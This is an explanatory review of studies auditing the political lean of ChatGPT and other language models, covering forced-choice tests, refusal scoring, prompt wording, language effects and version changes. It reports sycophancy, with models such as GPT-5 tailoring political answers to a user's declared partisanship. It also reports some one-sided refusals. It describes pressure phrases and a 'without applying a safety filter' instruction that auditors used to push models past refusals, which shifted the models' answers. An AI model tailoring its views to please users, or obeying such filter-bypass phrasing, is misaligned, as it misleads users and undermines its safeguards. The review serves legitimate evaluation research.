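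The *Public Choice* paper doesn't reply to these criticisms. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, comes closest to a reply. It compared GPT-4's answers with a Pew survey of real Americans, asking the model to answer 19 of the survey's questions as an average American, 200 times. A regression of GPT-4's answers on those of left-wing respondents gave a coefficient of 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the real average American. GPT-4's average American was therefore too left-wing. This claim is better founded than the one from 2023, but it concerns an impersonation rather than the model's own answers.

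They also addressed the criticism that nobody talks to a chatbot in questionnaires. They had GPT-4 write one-paragraph essays on the 19 themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, 20 of each, and used another language model to score how similar the texts were in meaning. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on 4, including American military supremacy, and tied on 2. The difference was not statistically significant on 4 themes.

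The essays are open answers in form, but the prompt asked for an opinion essay with arguments in defence of "your point of view", so GPT-4 still had to take a side. The naming problem also remains, because the 2025 paper uses "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" interchangeably, while the quiz answers and essays came from an API snapshot, gpt-4-0314.

### Ten models with and without pressure

Röttger and colleagues directly studied how forcing a choice affects models' answers. Some of the auditors whose work they reviewed defended forced choice as a way to reveal a model's real views. Only three of the twelve studies tested whether their results held under any change to the prompt. The two studies that did not force a choice let models write freely and then sorted the replies into agreement and disagreement.

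For their own experiments they used ten models, all at temperature zero: two snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (0613 and 1106), three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B. In the first experiment they asked "What is your opinion on the following proposition", followed by a PCT statement and the four options, but did not tell the model to pick one.

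Three of the four OpenAI models gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and the fourth, GPT-3.5 1106, gave one. Zephyr gave none either. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements, and the two Mistral versions had the highest rates, at 71.0% and 75.8%. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, although 22 of the 100 argued for only one side.

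They then added one of four phrases to the end of the prompt, each more forceful than the last:

- "Only answer with the label."
- An added statement that the model has to pick one of the four options.
- An added warning that otherwise "I will lose my job".
- A further warning that the user's grandmother will die.

Both GPT-3.5 snapshots gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements, and the 0613 snapshot answered more often as the phrases became more forceful. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the phrases included threats. The older Mistral version answered every statement under all four phrases. GPT-4 hardly responded to any of the phrases.

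That last result conflicts with the 80% that Narayanan and Kapoor got from GPT-4 under multiple choice. Under forced choice, GPT-4 nearly always answered in one study and nearly never did in the other. Röttger and colleagues write that their findings match the newsletter's, which is true of the unforced replies but not of the forced ones. The two teams used different wording and may have tested different versions of the model.

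The two teams' tests together cover all four combinations of format and pressure:

| | No pressure to take a side | Told to take a side |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed | Röttger and colleagues: GPT-3.5 gave at most one valid answer, GPT-4 none | Röttger and colleagues: GPT-3.5 answered at least 80.6%, GPT-4 almost none. AI Snake Oil: both about 80% |
| Own words | AI Snake Oil: GPT-3.5 refused on 33 of 62, GPT-4 on 52 | Röttger and colleagues: GPT-3.5 took no side in 8.7% of replies |

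The lower left cell is the closest to ordinary use, and most of the published PCT scores for ChatGPT come from the upper right.

### When the wording changes the answer

A model that picks an answer when forced to choose may not pick the same one each time. Röttger and colleagues asked the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 1106 and the older Mistral 7B, for their opinions in ten slightly different wordings, such as "view" instead of "opinion". All ten included the warning about the lost job.

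Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, but changing the wording could move a model's result farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5's answers switched between agreement and disagreement depending on the wording for 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did for 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

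In the final experiment, the researchers removed the answer options. They asked the two models to write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar about each statement, again using ten versions of the prompt. As in the later essays by Motoki's team, the model still had to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing fixed options with prose while still requiring the model to take a side. GPT-4 sorted the texts into agreement, disagreement and neither, and its labels matched the researchers' on at least 99% of a sample of 200.

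On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts and disagreed under most of the open ones. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues describe the change as a shift to the right on the economic axis and towards the libertarian end of the social one, but the number of reversals is small. For GPT-3.5, their percentages imply that four of six economic reversals were to the right, about what chance would produce, and 11 of 13 social reversals were towards the libertarian end.

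The social shift may have little to do with ideology. Agreement is the authoritarian answer on 31 of the PCT's 43 social statements, so a model that starts to disagree with more of them will tend to look more libertarian, whatever the statements are about. The models disagreed in 158 of the 200 sampled texts. The experiment shows that changing the format reversed GPT-3.5's position on nearly a third of the statements, but it is much weaker evidence that open answers have a different political lean.

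Open answers were a little more stable. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 statements across the ten open prompts, compared with 23 under multiple choice. The researchers warn that this may also come from the model's general tendency to disagree, since a model that rejects nearly every statement will rarely contradict itself.

### The same comparison in six open models

*LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale but tested no OpenAI models. It collected 156,240 replies to the PCT statements from six openly available models, including Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo. Each model answered every statement under 420 prompts, which combined 20 instructions with 21 descriptions of a person to impersonate. Half the comparison used closed prompts, which required the model to choose one of the four options and explain its choice. The open prompts set no limits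 on the answer. A Mistral model classified the open replies, with 87% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

To measure the gap between formats they used the total variation distance. For each statement, they worked out how often the model agreed, disagreed or took no side in each format:

TVD = ½ · ( |agree(open) − agree(closed)| + |disagree(open) − disagree(closed)| + |none(open) − none(closed)| )

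The distance is 0 if the format makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap. Suppose a model agrees with a statement under all ten closed prompts, while under ten open prompts it agrees four times, disagrees three times and takes no side three times. The distance is then ½ · (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Without a persona, Llama 3 agreed with many statements in the closed format. In the open format, which did not require it to take a stance, it disagreed more often and also took no side more often. Röttger and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The gap between formats grew when Llama 3 impersonated someone on the far right.

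In all six models the gap was much smaller for left-leaning personas. Wright and colleagues take this as stronger evidence that the models are left-leaning by default. Another possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid writing far-right prose, so a model will tick a far-right box on request but write something more moderate when asked for a paragraph. In that case the small gap for left-leaning personas would reflect what the models will write at length rather than what they say without a persona.

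The explanations varied less than the positions. The researchers looked for "tropes", meaning arguments that recur in many replies, and found 584 in about 70,000 open answers. On the PCT's social-values statements, 32 tropes, including the argument that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances, appeared under left-wing, right-wing and neutral-to-mainstream prompts alike. But the method discards about 95% of all sentences as too rare, too common or otherwise unsuitable, and a text's slant may well lie in those sentences.

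These experiments probably overstate how unstable today's ChatGPT is. Wright and colleagues could not run large models at full precision, and the two models in Röttger and colleagues' wording tests were small or are now old. By contrast, *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of how easily arguments sway a model, cites a 2024 finding that models with at least 34 billion parameters give consistent value judgements across paraphrases, languages and question types, and are sometimes more consistent than people.

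### How to score a refusal

An auditor who allows refusals has to decide how to score them. In a hypothetical test of 62 statements, left-leaning answers score −1 and right-leaning answers score +1. A model answers five statements, about as many as GPT-4 answered directly for Narayanan and Kapoor, and refuses the rest. All five answers lean left. If the auditor drops the refusals, the mean is −5/5 = −1, the most left-wing score possible. If the auditor counts them as zero, the mean is −5/62, or about −0.08, which looks almost neutral.

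A model that gives 50 left-leaning answers and 12 refusals scores −1 if refusals are excluded and −0.81 if they count as zero. In general, counting refusals as zero multiplies the mean of the answers by the share of statements answered, so the choice of method hardly matters for a model that usually answers but determines the result for one that usually refuses.

| Statements answered, all left-leaning | Refusals dropped | Refusals count as zero | Refusals replaced by right-leaning answers |
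|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 62 | −1 | −0.08 | +0.84 |
| 50 of 62 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.61 |

The last column is an extreme case, but it shows how little we can infer from five answers about the other 57. With 50 answers, the model leans left even under the least favorable assumption.

Scoring a non-answer as zero is not neutral either, because it counts the non-answer as a centrist view. Survey researchers face the same problem with middle options. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) explains that people choose them when they hold a moderate view, are undecided or would rather not say. The paper also notes that nobody had studied how models respond to a forced choice that includes "I choose not to answer". That option would at least distinguish unwillingness to answer from moderate views and indecision.

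Some auditors repeat a question until the model answers, as Rozado's scripts did up to ten times, so a rare reply can become the recorded one. If a model takes a side in one reply out of ten, ten attempts will produce a usable answer 65% of the time, and the score sheet will look the same as for a model that answered on the first attempt.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a procedure that automatically removes any reply that contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or is under 50 characters, before seven bias-detection tools score the rest. All seven tools need text, so the refusals get no score. A long reply that begins "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" and then sets out both sides would pass this filter, though Narayanan and Kapoor would have called it a refusal.

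Excluding refusals from a score is most misleading when the refusals are one-sided. In early 2024, Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT for pictures of their 19 themes from left-wing and right-wing perspectives. It refused three of the right-wing requests, on racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people, and none of the left-wing ones.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) records whether a system takes a position separately from which position it takes. Replies that discuss an issue without taking a position count as refusals. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, Anthropic's Claude gave strongly conservative users a position on abortion 35% of the time and almost never gave one to anyone else. An average of the positions Claude took on abortion would therefore reflect almost only its answers to strongly conservative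 users. Reporting how often a system takes a position alongside its average position takes no extra work, and would have made most of the early Political Compass Test scores for ChatGPT easier to interpret.

### A hidden tendency or an invented opinion

Defenders of forced choice can argue that it reveals a tendency that refusals hide. If the forced answers were arbitrary, the scores should scatter around the centre, but GPT-3.5 stayed in one quadrant under all ten wordings and never contradicted itself on 39 of the 62 statements. A habit of agreeing can't explain this. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 PCT statements on which agreement is the right-wing answer and 20 on which it is the left-wing one. A model that agreed with everything would therefore land on the right, but all six models in that study scored clearly left.

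A chatbot that declines to give political opinions may still be biased. One reader of AI Snake Oil objected that a model trained to withhold its opinions still has the same weights, the numbers that determine its output, so its analysis may have the same slant.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B because its weights are public. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, and gave the model 84 unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Before it was trained as an assistant, the model completed many of them as an activist would, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. After the training, it wrote balanced summaries, and its internal scores covered less than a quarter of their former range. The partisan direction was still there,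 and Tam argues that it could be reactivated.

This supports the idea that a model with partisan internal structure can still give balanced replies, but not the claim that forced choices reveal that structure. Nearly all of the assistant's internal scores leaned slightly Republican, while forced-choice tests usually place language models on the left. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean may be an artefact of the format, because a model that has to agree or disagree can't say that both sides have a point, and its fallback answers may happen to be ones that a quiz codes as progressive.

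The political leaning a model shows in forced choices also depends on the questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models two forced-choice tests. The models leaned left on the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. When they had to vote on real Swiss referenda, they were closest to the centrist and centre-right parties, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative. This suggests that forced choices do not measure a general outlook, and it shows that forcing a choice does not by itself produce a left-wing result.

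The two views may each be right about different statements. Forcing probably brought out a tendency when GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under every wording, but the auditor's prompt created the opinion when "view" and "thoughts" produced opposite answers. A better test would check whether the model's unforced writing slants the same way as its forced answers on the subjects where those answers were stable. None of these experiments ran that test on ChatGPT, since even the open prompts that came closest demanded an opinion.

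Evidence from a more ordinary task, writing assistance, suggests that many users would never see the opinions that models give when forced to choose. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models by requesting help with texts on 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. When the request was neutral, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the issues, and GPT did not mostly refuse on any issue. When the request specified a side, the models wrote for that side in at least half of their texts on at least 97% of the issues. But on seven issues, GPT mostly supported the proposition after a neutral request, so users could receive an opinion they hadn't asked for.

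## Experiments that change the wording, the language or the apparent asker

Even when the answer format is fixed, rephrasing the instruction, translating the question or describing the asker can change an audit's result. Researchers have tested all three, but only some of the tests used OpenAI's models. Information about the asker has the largest effect. In one experiment, GPT-5's answers mostly agreed with Democrats when the prompt included no information about the asker, and mostly with Republicans when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

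### Sampling settings and phrasing

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, examined which technical choices change a PCT score. They used small open versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3, and no OpenAI model. They gave each model the test with Röttger and colleagues' ten instructions and with two values for each of three sampling settings: temperature, top-k (how many of the most likely next fragments the software may pick from) and the number of beams (how many candidate replies it develops in parallel before keeping the best).

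Temperature and top-k made no detectable difference to any model's average score. The number of beams shifted Falcon's economic and social scores and Llama's social score. Phrasing shifted the economic scores of all four models, but only Gemma's social score.

Temperature may still matter in an audit. The test for each setting pooled all ten phrasings, so the larger effect of phrasing could easily have hidden a small effect of temperature. The test also compared averages, whereas temperature mainly changes how much the answers vary.

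Kamal and colleagues also trained the models further on four collections of political text, such as news articles, and four of non-political text, such as film reviews and mathematics problems. Most scores changed, and the non-political text changed them at least as often as the political text. If large models behave similarly, a ChatGPT update could change its PCT score even if the update had nothing to do with politics.

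### Eight features of the prompt at once

Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the prompt at the same time. For each model and test condition, they drew 300 of the 134,400 possible combinations, using a sampling scheme that covers every option about equally. Each of the 14 languages came up about 21 times. They then tested each sampled combination on all 62 statements. They used only Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, so applying the effect sizes below to ChatGPT is an extrapolation.

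| Feature | Options | Effect on the PCT coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 14 | Among the largest, often 0.5 to 0.8 points; strongest on the economic axis |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 | Among the largest; matters on the social axis for some models |
| Symbols for the answers (A, a, 1 or 0) | 4 | Also singled out as influential, but undetectable on Qwen 3 8B's social score |
| Order of answers and symbols | 4 | Matters on the social axis for some models |
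| Introductory note about the test | 6 | Mostly modest, with a slight pull towards the centre |
| Question or options first | 2 | Consistently smaller than language |
| Length and wording of a political role | 2 and 5 | Only in role-playing runs; long descriptions push larger models further out |

They also ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, which had the smallest effect of all on the larger models.

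A shift of 0.5 to 0.8 points is modest, smaller than the effect of reversing the answer to one typical economic statement. Changing the language also usually left the overall arrangement of positions intact. A model playing a libertarian left-winger stayed nearer to that corner than to the opposite one in every language. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted scores about as much as French or German did, so the size of the shift doesn't simply depend on how much training text a language has. Debevc and colleagues think that the models apply the same political outlook everywhere and that translation slightly changes the result. This is plausible, though they varied only the language, not the country.

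One introductory note, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect than the others. In English-language runs where the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, it moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. When no role was assigned, agreement with the PCT's statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on a four-option scale. Auditors who add forceful phrases to stop a model from refusing may therefore also change its answers.

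When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they scored 0.33 points further left on the economic axis, and their social scores varied only about half as much between prompts. However, the reasoning and non-reasoning modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

### Language and counterarguments in GPT-4o and GPT-5

Most of the evidence on how language affects OpenAI's models comes from geopolitical questions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 24 issues such as Kashmir, Tibet and the Arab Spring. They asked each question directly in three paraphrases and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they changed the prompt in four ways and counted the issues on which the stance changed.

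| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A short argument against the model's stance | 2 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Short arguments for both sides | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| The question turned around | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| The languages of the countries involved | 6 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same stance on all 24 direct questions, which no other pair of models did. Each was inconsistent across paraphrases on only one issue, but took a different stance on nine of the 24 under at least one of the four changes. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, but after a brief counterargument it answered that they had not been the main motivation.

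The count of nine probably overstates how easily the models' answers change. Alali and colleagues ran the models at a fairly high temperature and never repeated an unchanged set of prompts, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Some of their reversed questions also weren't true opposites. They paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, and a respondent can consistently answer yes to both. For disputes between countries with different languages, they translated the question into both languages and counted a change in either, so translation had two chances to change the answer.

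Even so, language looks more important here than it did on the PCT. GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that text in each language mostly supports that country's case, and that the model draws on it. But a question in Turkish about the Aegean probably comes from a Turk, so the language may work as an asker cue, meaning information in the prompt about who is asking. They don't consider this possibility, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

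### Loaded words and premises

A user can also reveal a political side through vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differ only in contested terms. In one pair, the first question asks whether Britain should give the Ukrainian government military help against "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second asks whether it should help "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". They put the pairs to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which they accessed through an API with its reasoning switched off.

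In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna's answers to the two vocabularies differed by 1.01 points on a five-point scale, and in 20.9% of pairs they fell on opposite sides of the issue. This happened in at most 0.9% of pairs for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the models wrote up to 50 words instead of picking an option, the gap for GPT-6 Luna shrank to 0.36 points, and the three companies' models switched sides in only 1.2% of pairs on average. A multiple-choice audit of GPT-6 Luna would therefore exaggerate how often a loaded word changes which side the model takes.

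Some of this movement is reasonable. "Unprovoked invasion" and "special military operation" contradict each other as descriptions of the war, so a respondent who accepts the description given has reason to answer differently. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the paper's test of slanted premises, where the gap for GPT-6 Luna was 0.92 points in multiple choice and 0.70 in prose. A prose question like "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" calls for an explanation, and a model that gives one will appear to have moved right.

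Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point to research showing that human survey respondents are sensitive to framing too. This undercuts an argument by Kamal and colleagues, who tested no humans but treat sensitivity to phrasing as a sign that the PCT is invalid for models because humans supposedly don't have it.

### Telling the model who is asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what it infers the user believes or wants. Research on it has mostly developed separately from political audits. Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam connect the two in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, arguing that an audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to the auditor.

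In April 2026, one audit tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and four models from other companies through an API gateway, with no system prompt. The questions were the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test (PCT), 25 items from Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 Pew poll questions that real Democrats and Republicans had answered. The audit then repeated the PCT, the typology items and the 500 poll questions with the widest partisan gaps under six conditions, for a total of 30,990 responses.

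The conditions differed only in what came before the question. One had no introduction. In the two most important, the asker wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. In the other three, the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress, or a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

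To decide whether an answer to a poll question was closer to Democrats or to Republicans, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance. It treats each group's answers as sand heaped on the options and measures how much sand has to move, and how far, to turn one set of heaps into the other. The main experiment collected one letter per question, so all of the model's sand sits on one option. If the model picks option k out of n evenly spaced options, and p(i) is the share of a party's supporters who chose option i, the distance is

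W = Σ p(i) · |i − k| / (n − 1)

In an invented example, a question has the options "a lot", "some", "a little" and "nothing". Democrats split 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% across these options, and Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the model answers "a lot", 30% of the Democrats are one step away and 10% are two steps away, so Democrats are 0.5 steps away on average. Dividing by the three steps between the extremes gives 0.17.

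| Model's answer | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Some | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| A little | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The first two answers count as closer to Democrats and the last two as closer to Republicans, so moving one step from "some" to "a little" changes which party the answer is closer to. The distance to Democrats can't be less than 0.17, because Democrats don't all agree with each other.

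Without an asker cue, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the full set of poll questions the lean was mild, with 57% to 63% of answers closer to Democrats. It was clearer on the 500 most partisan questions, where the cues had these effects:

| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats, range over six models |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no information |
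| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model. GPT-5 was one of the two models that reacted most, with only about 15% of its answers still closer to Democrats. Measured by distance, GPT-4o reacted least of all the models. On the PCT, which the paper scores from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47, while GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50 and stayed on the left. The think-tank cues produced the same pattern on a smaller scale.

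These results are robust to random variation in the models' answers. Törnberg and Schimmel ran the poll questions three more times with no cue, with the conservative cue and with the progressive cue, and once at temperature zero. Every model still reacted much more to the conservative cue than to the progressive one.

### What the asymmetry can show

The rightward shift under the conservative cue was about eight times as large as the leftward shift under the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the models tailor their answers to a default asker when the prompt names none. On this account, the multiple-choice format suggests an academic who would like a left-leaning answer, so the models give one. A progressive cue then adds little new information, while a conservative cue contradicts the default.

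There are at least two other explanations. The models may have been so close to the left end of the measure that a progressive cue could not move them further left (a ceiling effect). Or they may have a left-leaning default that does not depend on any imagined asker, and a strong cue overrides it.

A ceiling effect certainly contributes to the difference between the cues. The eightfold ratio comes from Wasserstein distances, which can't fall to zero for a model that gives one answer where Democrats give several. On the 30 most partisan questions, GPT-5's average distance to Democrats was 0.172 without a cue and 0.186 with the progressive one, so it moved slightly away from them. With the extra runs included, the average progressive shift in distance to Democrats over all six models was zero to three decimals, and a ratio with such a small denominator means little. Counting answers shows a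 smaller difference between the cues. The progressive cue added 10 to 17 points to a share that could have risen by at most 30, which is less than the drop under the conservative cue but more than the "almost nothing" reported in the paper's discussion.

Törnberg and Schimmel rely heavily on a correlation across the six models. Models that leaned further left at baseline tended to shift further right under the conservative cue (r = +0.80). They call this the signature of accommodation, because a model with a firm left-wing lean should shift little for a conservative asker.

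The correlation can't carry this weight.

With only six data points, the usual 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.80 runs from about zero to 0.98. The correlation is also partly arithmetic, because the shift is measured from the baseline. If a strong cue moves every model to roughly +0.5, a model that starts at −1.3 shifts by 1.8 and one that starts at −0.5 shifts by 1.0, regardless of why they move.

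A ceiling effect would produce the same correlation, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, and so would a real default that the cue overrides. At most, the correlation counts against the idea that the more left-wing models are harder to shift when a conservative asks. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, also don't fit it well. They started almost level on the PCT, but GPT-5 moved two and a half times as far.

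Their more direct evidence is a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions. Before answering, each model had to name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no cue about the asker, the models named the Democrat-coded option 75% of the time and the Republican-coded one 11% of the time. The Democrat-coded share rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

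This fits the theory, but a model may assume that a researcher wants the answer it would give anyway. The models also rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost the midpoint, and we would expect a lower rating if the models were adapting their answers to someone they took to be left-wing.

A better test is to replace the imagined academic with somebody else. In a smaller experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel used an "ordinary American", a student doing civics homework and a retiree who got the survey in the mail. If the lean came mostly from adapting answers to an academic, it should be much smaller when the asker is a retiree.

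| Asker, 30 most partisan questions | GPT-4o's distance to Democrats | GPT-5's distance to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.276 | 0.172 |
| Student | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| Retiree | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Ordinary American | 0.296 | 0.315 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.645 | 0.816 |

GPT-4o's answers hardly changed. GPT-5's changed more, but even when the asker was presented as an ordinary American, they moved only about a fifth of the way to the answers it gives a conservative. Tailoring answers to an imagined academic may therefore explain a small part of GPT-5's lean and almost none of GPT-4o's. The theory could still be right if the models also predict that retirees want left-leaning answers, but nobody asked them about retirees.

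The simplest explanation for these numbers is a left-leaning default that shifts when the asker identifies as conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the baseline lean is real and don't claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt. They present strong evidence of sycophancy towards a declared partisan, but the inferred auditor in their title remains a hypothesis.

A model could misread even an explicit cue such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. The Heritage Foundation cue only names the asker's employer, and it still moved the answers to the right, which suggests that role-playing doesn't explain the whole effect. It may still explain some of the larger shift under the explicit cue.

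Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put short biographies of invented users before questions from national election surveys. Compared with a politically neutral user, a liberal user moved GPT-6 Luna's answers by 0.51 points on the five-point scale, while a conservative one moved them by only 0.17 points in the other direction. Six of the eight models in this comparison reacted more to the liberal user, the reverse of what Törnberg and Schimmel found.

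The starting points probably explain much of the difference. An explicitly neutral user may draw a model towards the middle of the scale, which leaves it room to move left, whereas a model with no information about the user already starts on the left. The questions also differed, because Törnberg and Schimmel had picked the ones that divide the parties most. Either way, models don't generally accommodate conservatives more than liberals, and the size of the asymmetry depends on the auditor's baseline.

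The biographies also varied the user's race, age, education and gender. The first three each moved GPT-6 Luna by 0.06 points or less. Describing the user as non-binary instead of as a man moved it 0.17 points in the liberal direction, which is as far as the word "conservative" moved it in the opposite direction. If consumer ChatGPT reacts similarly to stored memories, a remark about the user's politics should matter far more than the user's age or education.

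## Repeated tests across model versions

OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times, so a score from 2023 may not describe the ChatGPT of 2026. Several teams have repeated political tests on successive versions to see whether its political lean has changed. GPT-4 scored closer to the centre than GPT-3.5 but stayed clearly on the left. For later models, auditors disagree even about the direction of the change, and most of them changed other things between tests as well as the model.

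### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The cleanest comparison is *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* by Erik Weber and three colleagues, who gave the PCT through the API to two dated snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314. They used an opening prompt to instruct the model to pick one of the options without explanation, and ran the test 100 times on each snapshot. They then assigned the model a role from each corner of the compass and ran the test another 100 times per role.

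| Assigned role | GPT-3.5 (economic, social) | GPT-4 (economic, social) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.59, −6.07 | −5.40, −4.73 |
| Libertarian left | −6.34, −6.47 | −6.11, −5.51 |
| Authoritarian left | −7.10, −2.95 | −6.37, +2.21 |
| Libertarian right | +2.06, +1.88 | +1.78, −3.02 |
| Authoritarian right | +2.80, +3.84 | +3.06, +4.86 |

Without a role, GPT-4 scored 1.2 points less left-wing and 1.3 points less libertarian. Chance can't explain these differences. If we draw one run of each model at random, GPT-4's is further right about 91% of the time and less libertarian about 95%. Weber and colleagues still judge the reduction negligible in size. On the economic axis, it is roughly the change in score when a respondent switches from one extreme answer to the other on a single typical statement.

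The two snapshots may have taken the same side on nearly every statement and differed mainly in how strongly they answered. GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" options in 31% of its answers, and GPT-4 did so in 3%. Under the item weights used in *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), replacing "strongly agree" with "agree" on an economic statement moves the score by about 0.2 points. Softening 28% of the answers in this way would move the economic score by up to 1.1 points and the social score by up to 1.3, which is almost the whole gap. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that all the softened answers were left-libertarian, and it is rough because the 31% and 3% also include the role-playing runs.

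The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also looks small compared with the differences between auditors' results. Fujimoto and Takemoto had tested the same GPT-3.5 snapshot with another prompt and scoring rule, and their result converts to about −3.0 on the economic axis. That is 3.6 points from Weber and colleagues' figure, or three times the gap between the models. Anyone who compared Fujimoto and Takemoto's GPT-3.5 result with Weber and colleagues' GPT-4 result would conclude that ChatGPT had moved left.

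The versions differed more clearly when they were asked to play roles. GPT-4 landed in the assigned quadrant every time, while GPT-3.5 missed the authoritarian left and the libertarian right. (The paper's text counts the authoritarian right as a third miss, but its own averages put GPT-3.5 in the correct quadrant.) *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) treats such adaptability as a property separate from bias. With no role, GPT-3.5 scored almost the same as it did when playing a left-libertarian, and GPT-4 fell only 0.7 to 0.8 points short of its scores in that role.

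Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu also found a rightward shift in a 2025 paper titled *"Turning right"?*. Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, reported for the news site PsyPost that they collected 3,000 PCT responses from each GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 model they tested. They used developer access, three accounts and the default level of randomness, and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones. The newer versions scored further right, but all stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The PsyPost headline would be accurate even for a model that moved only from −6 to −5, which is still well to the left.

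Hedrih gives no figure for the size of the shift. Liu and colleagues say that they controlled for user interaction and language, and that the shift was not directly linked to changes in the training data. Outsiders would have difficulty establishing the latter, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

### Brookings' tests on the website

For *The politics of AI*, researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared two publicly available versions of ChatGPT in mid-April 2023: the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the paid version with GPT-4. Their prompt told the chatbot to consider only facts and to reply "Support" or "Not support". They put each assertion in a positive and a negative form, opened a new chat for each query and asked three times.

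GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answers to most of the published examples. Both supported single-payer healthcare, a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on high incomes, and both rejected the opposite statements. This is consistent with GPT-4 mostly softening GPT-3.5's answers, because a two-option test can't register a softer answer.

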